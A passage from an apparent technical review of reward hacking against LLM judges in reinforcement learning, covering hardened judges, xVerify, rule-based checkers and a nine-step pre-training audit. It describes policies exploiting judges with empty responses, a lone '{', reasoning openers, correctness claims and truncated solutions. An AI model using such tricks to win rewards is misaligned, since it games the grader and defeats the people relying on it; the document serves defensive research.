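| Master-RM (32B) | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 86.8 |

The extra rejections didn't make the judges reject too much. But most of the fall in the average rate, from 12.6 to 1.1 percent, had already happened in Multi-sub RM, which was trained only on ordinary responses. The truncated solutions mainly fixed the remaining weaknesses, such as Multi-sub RM's acceptance of the reasoning opener on 10.9 percent of open-ended questions. The labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two thirds of empty responses, but training on its verdicts on real answers evidently didn't pass on that weakness.

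Ordinary labels don't always have this effect. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to check answers, it became easier to exploit. Their judge was given the question and wrote out its reasoning, so several differences could explain the different result.

Retraining a judge on opening lines may still leave it open to other phrases. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as those announcing a final check, could also mislead a judge, but leave these for later work. They tested the Master-RMs on fixed responses and didn't report training a policy against these judges.

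### A hardened judge under training

*AdvJudge-Zero* provides the best test of a retrained judge during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues first collected short texts that several judges wrongly accept as answers. They then fine-tuned judges on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, which the judges should accept. The other half, which they should reject, included the collected texts, realistic wrong answers, and solutions with the texts embedded in them.

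This training lowered Qwen3-30B's false-positive rate from 98.3 to 0.4 percent on texts that were found with other families of models and that the judge hadn't seen in training. The same recipe failed on Omni-Judge, whose rate rose from 30.4 to 32.3 percent. Omni-Judge's training examples came mostly from a couple of kinds of text. When the researchers gave nine kinds equal weight, the rate fell to 10.0 percent, which suggests that the variety of the examples mattered more than their number.

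The published Master-RM accepted 1.0 percent of unfamiliar texts, and Multi-sub RM accepted 1.5 percent. This difference is too small to show that the truncated solutions helped on those texts.

In the training test, a policy with half a billion parameters trained for 500 steps on 500 problems, with either the ordinary or the hardened Qwen3-30B judge as its only source of reward. The researchers ran each condition ten times on MATH and ten times on GSM8K. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the run's 8,000 responses.

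| | Ordinary judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs on MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs on GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average wrongly accepted responses per MATH run | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted MATH responses that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |

The difference between three collapses and none could easily be due to chance, but the median number of wrongly accepted responses on GSM8K also fell, from 86 to 17. Across both datasets, 88 percent of the ordinary judge's false positives were empty responses. The hardened judge cut these from 11,594 to 74.

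Even with the hardened judge, the policy's responses shrank to under 30 words on average in two of the ten MATH runs. The experiment used the simpler training recipe, so it doesn't show that balancing the kinds of example helps during training. The ordinary judge did less harm to a larger policy. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the level that counts as collapse.

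A judge can do well in tests on fixed responses and still fail as a reward. General-Verifier accepted under 4 percent of the collected texts on every dataset, yet all five runs that used it as the reward collapsed. The policies learned to send solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge wrote its own answer while scoring them, then approved it. Truncated solutions like those in Master-RM's training data would have been a more revealing test.

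None of these studies measured whether retraining made the judges less sensitive to template changes. Fine-tuning reduced this sensitivity in some few-shot classifiers but had little effect in others.

### Dedicated answer checkers

xVerify resisted worthless responses better than most judges, and neither policy trained against it in the studies by Huang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues exploited it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, built it to grade long, messy answers, not to resist reward hacking. It reads the question, the full response and the reference answer, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect directly.

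Its training data came from responses by 15 language models to questions from 17 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, with a different prompt each time, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and any responses on which the two labels disagreed. Comparing the two labels helps catch those that depend on the prompt.

The researchers then varied how the answers looked by renumbering multiple-choice options, rewriting mathematical answers in equivalent forms, and applying more than 1,000 changes to the sentence that states the final answer, such as different openings, boxes and punctuation. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples. Every version of xVerify, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, was over 95 percent accurate, including on seven datasets not used in training.

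These variations teach the model to ignore differences in format that don't affect whether an answer is right. A policy controls the format of its own response, so training on them is more relevant to exploitation than rewording the judge's instructions. But Chen and colleagues didn't test which part of the training makes xVerify hard to fool, and General-Verifier shows that training a model to check answers isn't enough by itself. xVerify also needs a reference answer, so it can't replace a judge of style or helpfulness.

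A program that checks math answers by fixed rules has no template, so it avoids template sensitivity. Huang and colleagues tested three such programs and found that the answers they accepted were correct more than 99 percent of the time. But the programs missed 14 percent of correct answers on average, and 22 percent on a harder dataset, because the answers had an unexpected form. On general science questions, one program missed more than half of the correct answers.

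The two-stage check, in which a model reviews the answers the program rejects, recovers some correct answers but doesn't protect against empty responses. The program rejects a lone "{" and passes it to the model, which may accept it. Rejecting any response without a readable answer before the model sees it would prevent this. But that rule would also reject correct answers in unusual formats, and a policy could still put a wrong answer in the required place.

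### An audit before training

Researchers can check a slot-filling judge for most of the known problems before training a policy against it. Lyu and colleagues spent about 12 hours auditing their judges on one small GPU, while an average training run took 4.8 hours on a much larger one.

1. **Check what the judge is about to write.** Run the exact training prompt on a few hundred real responses and record the option mass and the most probable token. Guo and colleagues found judges that were about to answer the quoted question instead of giving a verdict. If the option mass is low, move the slot or add an answer stem, then test the scores against known answers.

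2. **Choose the wording and measure its effect.** Let Yes mean accept and avoid negated questions, since reversals did the most damage in Jang and colleagues' tests. Then compare verdicts under two or three wordings with verdicts on repeated identical prompts, as *JudgeSense* does. If many verdicts change, set the threshold with labelled responses or average over templates.

3. **Send the judge worthless responses.** Include blanks, single symbols, reasoning openers, claims of correctness and solutions cut off before the answer, in several variants each. Use the same template, settings and extraction of the answer as in training. Look at the highest acceptance rate as well as the average, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly everything except one symbol. For mathematics, try the template without the question too.

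4. **Sample the policy.** Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting policy, about 5 percent of what one training run produces. Use the sample to work out each flaw's exposure per step, and compare it with 1.92, the lowest level at which any flaw spread in their main runs. They decided not to train against Qwen3.8-27B because its figure would have stayed below 0.17.

5. **Allow for the length of the run.** A flaw that never appears in 4,000 samples could still make up about 0.075 percent of responses. If the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, that is up to 0.17 undeserved rewards per step at 256 responses. Lyu and colleagues' formula for timing would then put the start of exploitation near step 1,700. That is far beyond the 300 steps they tested, so it is only a rough guide, but a long run needs a larger sample.

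6. **Repeat the calculation on hard problems.** All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs happened there. For accept-or-reject rewards, they also give a score that takes difficulty into account:

$$\text{propensity} \times \frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1 - q_0)}},$$

where FPR is the flaw's false-positive rate and $q_0$ is the share of the policy's ordinary responses that the judge accepts. Only a positive score means that training initially favours the flaw.

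7. **Test handles in real answers if the reward is continuous.** Exposure misses phrases that raise the margin without changing the verdict. Add a phrase, a claim of authority or some padding to right and wrong answers, and check whether the margin rises across many questions.

8. **Repair the judge, then repeat the audit.** Blocking a single string isn't enough, because the policy moved on to another flaw when Lyu and colleagues tried it. Retrain on many kinds of worthless response or change the judge, and keep some kinds out of the retraining for the new test.

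9. **Keep an independent check during training.** Every ten steps or so, grade a sample with a program, a different judge or a person, and never use those grades as a reward. Stop if the reward rises while the independent grades fall, as happened in Huang and colleagues' run, or if responses suddenly become very short, as in the run that first exposed the empty openers. With a log-probability reward, record the option mass as well.
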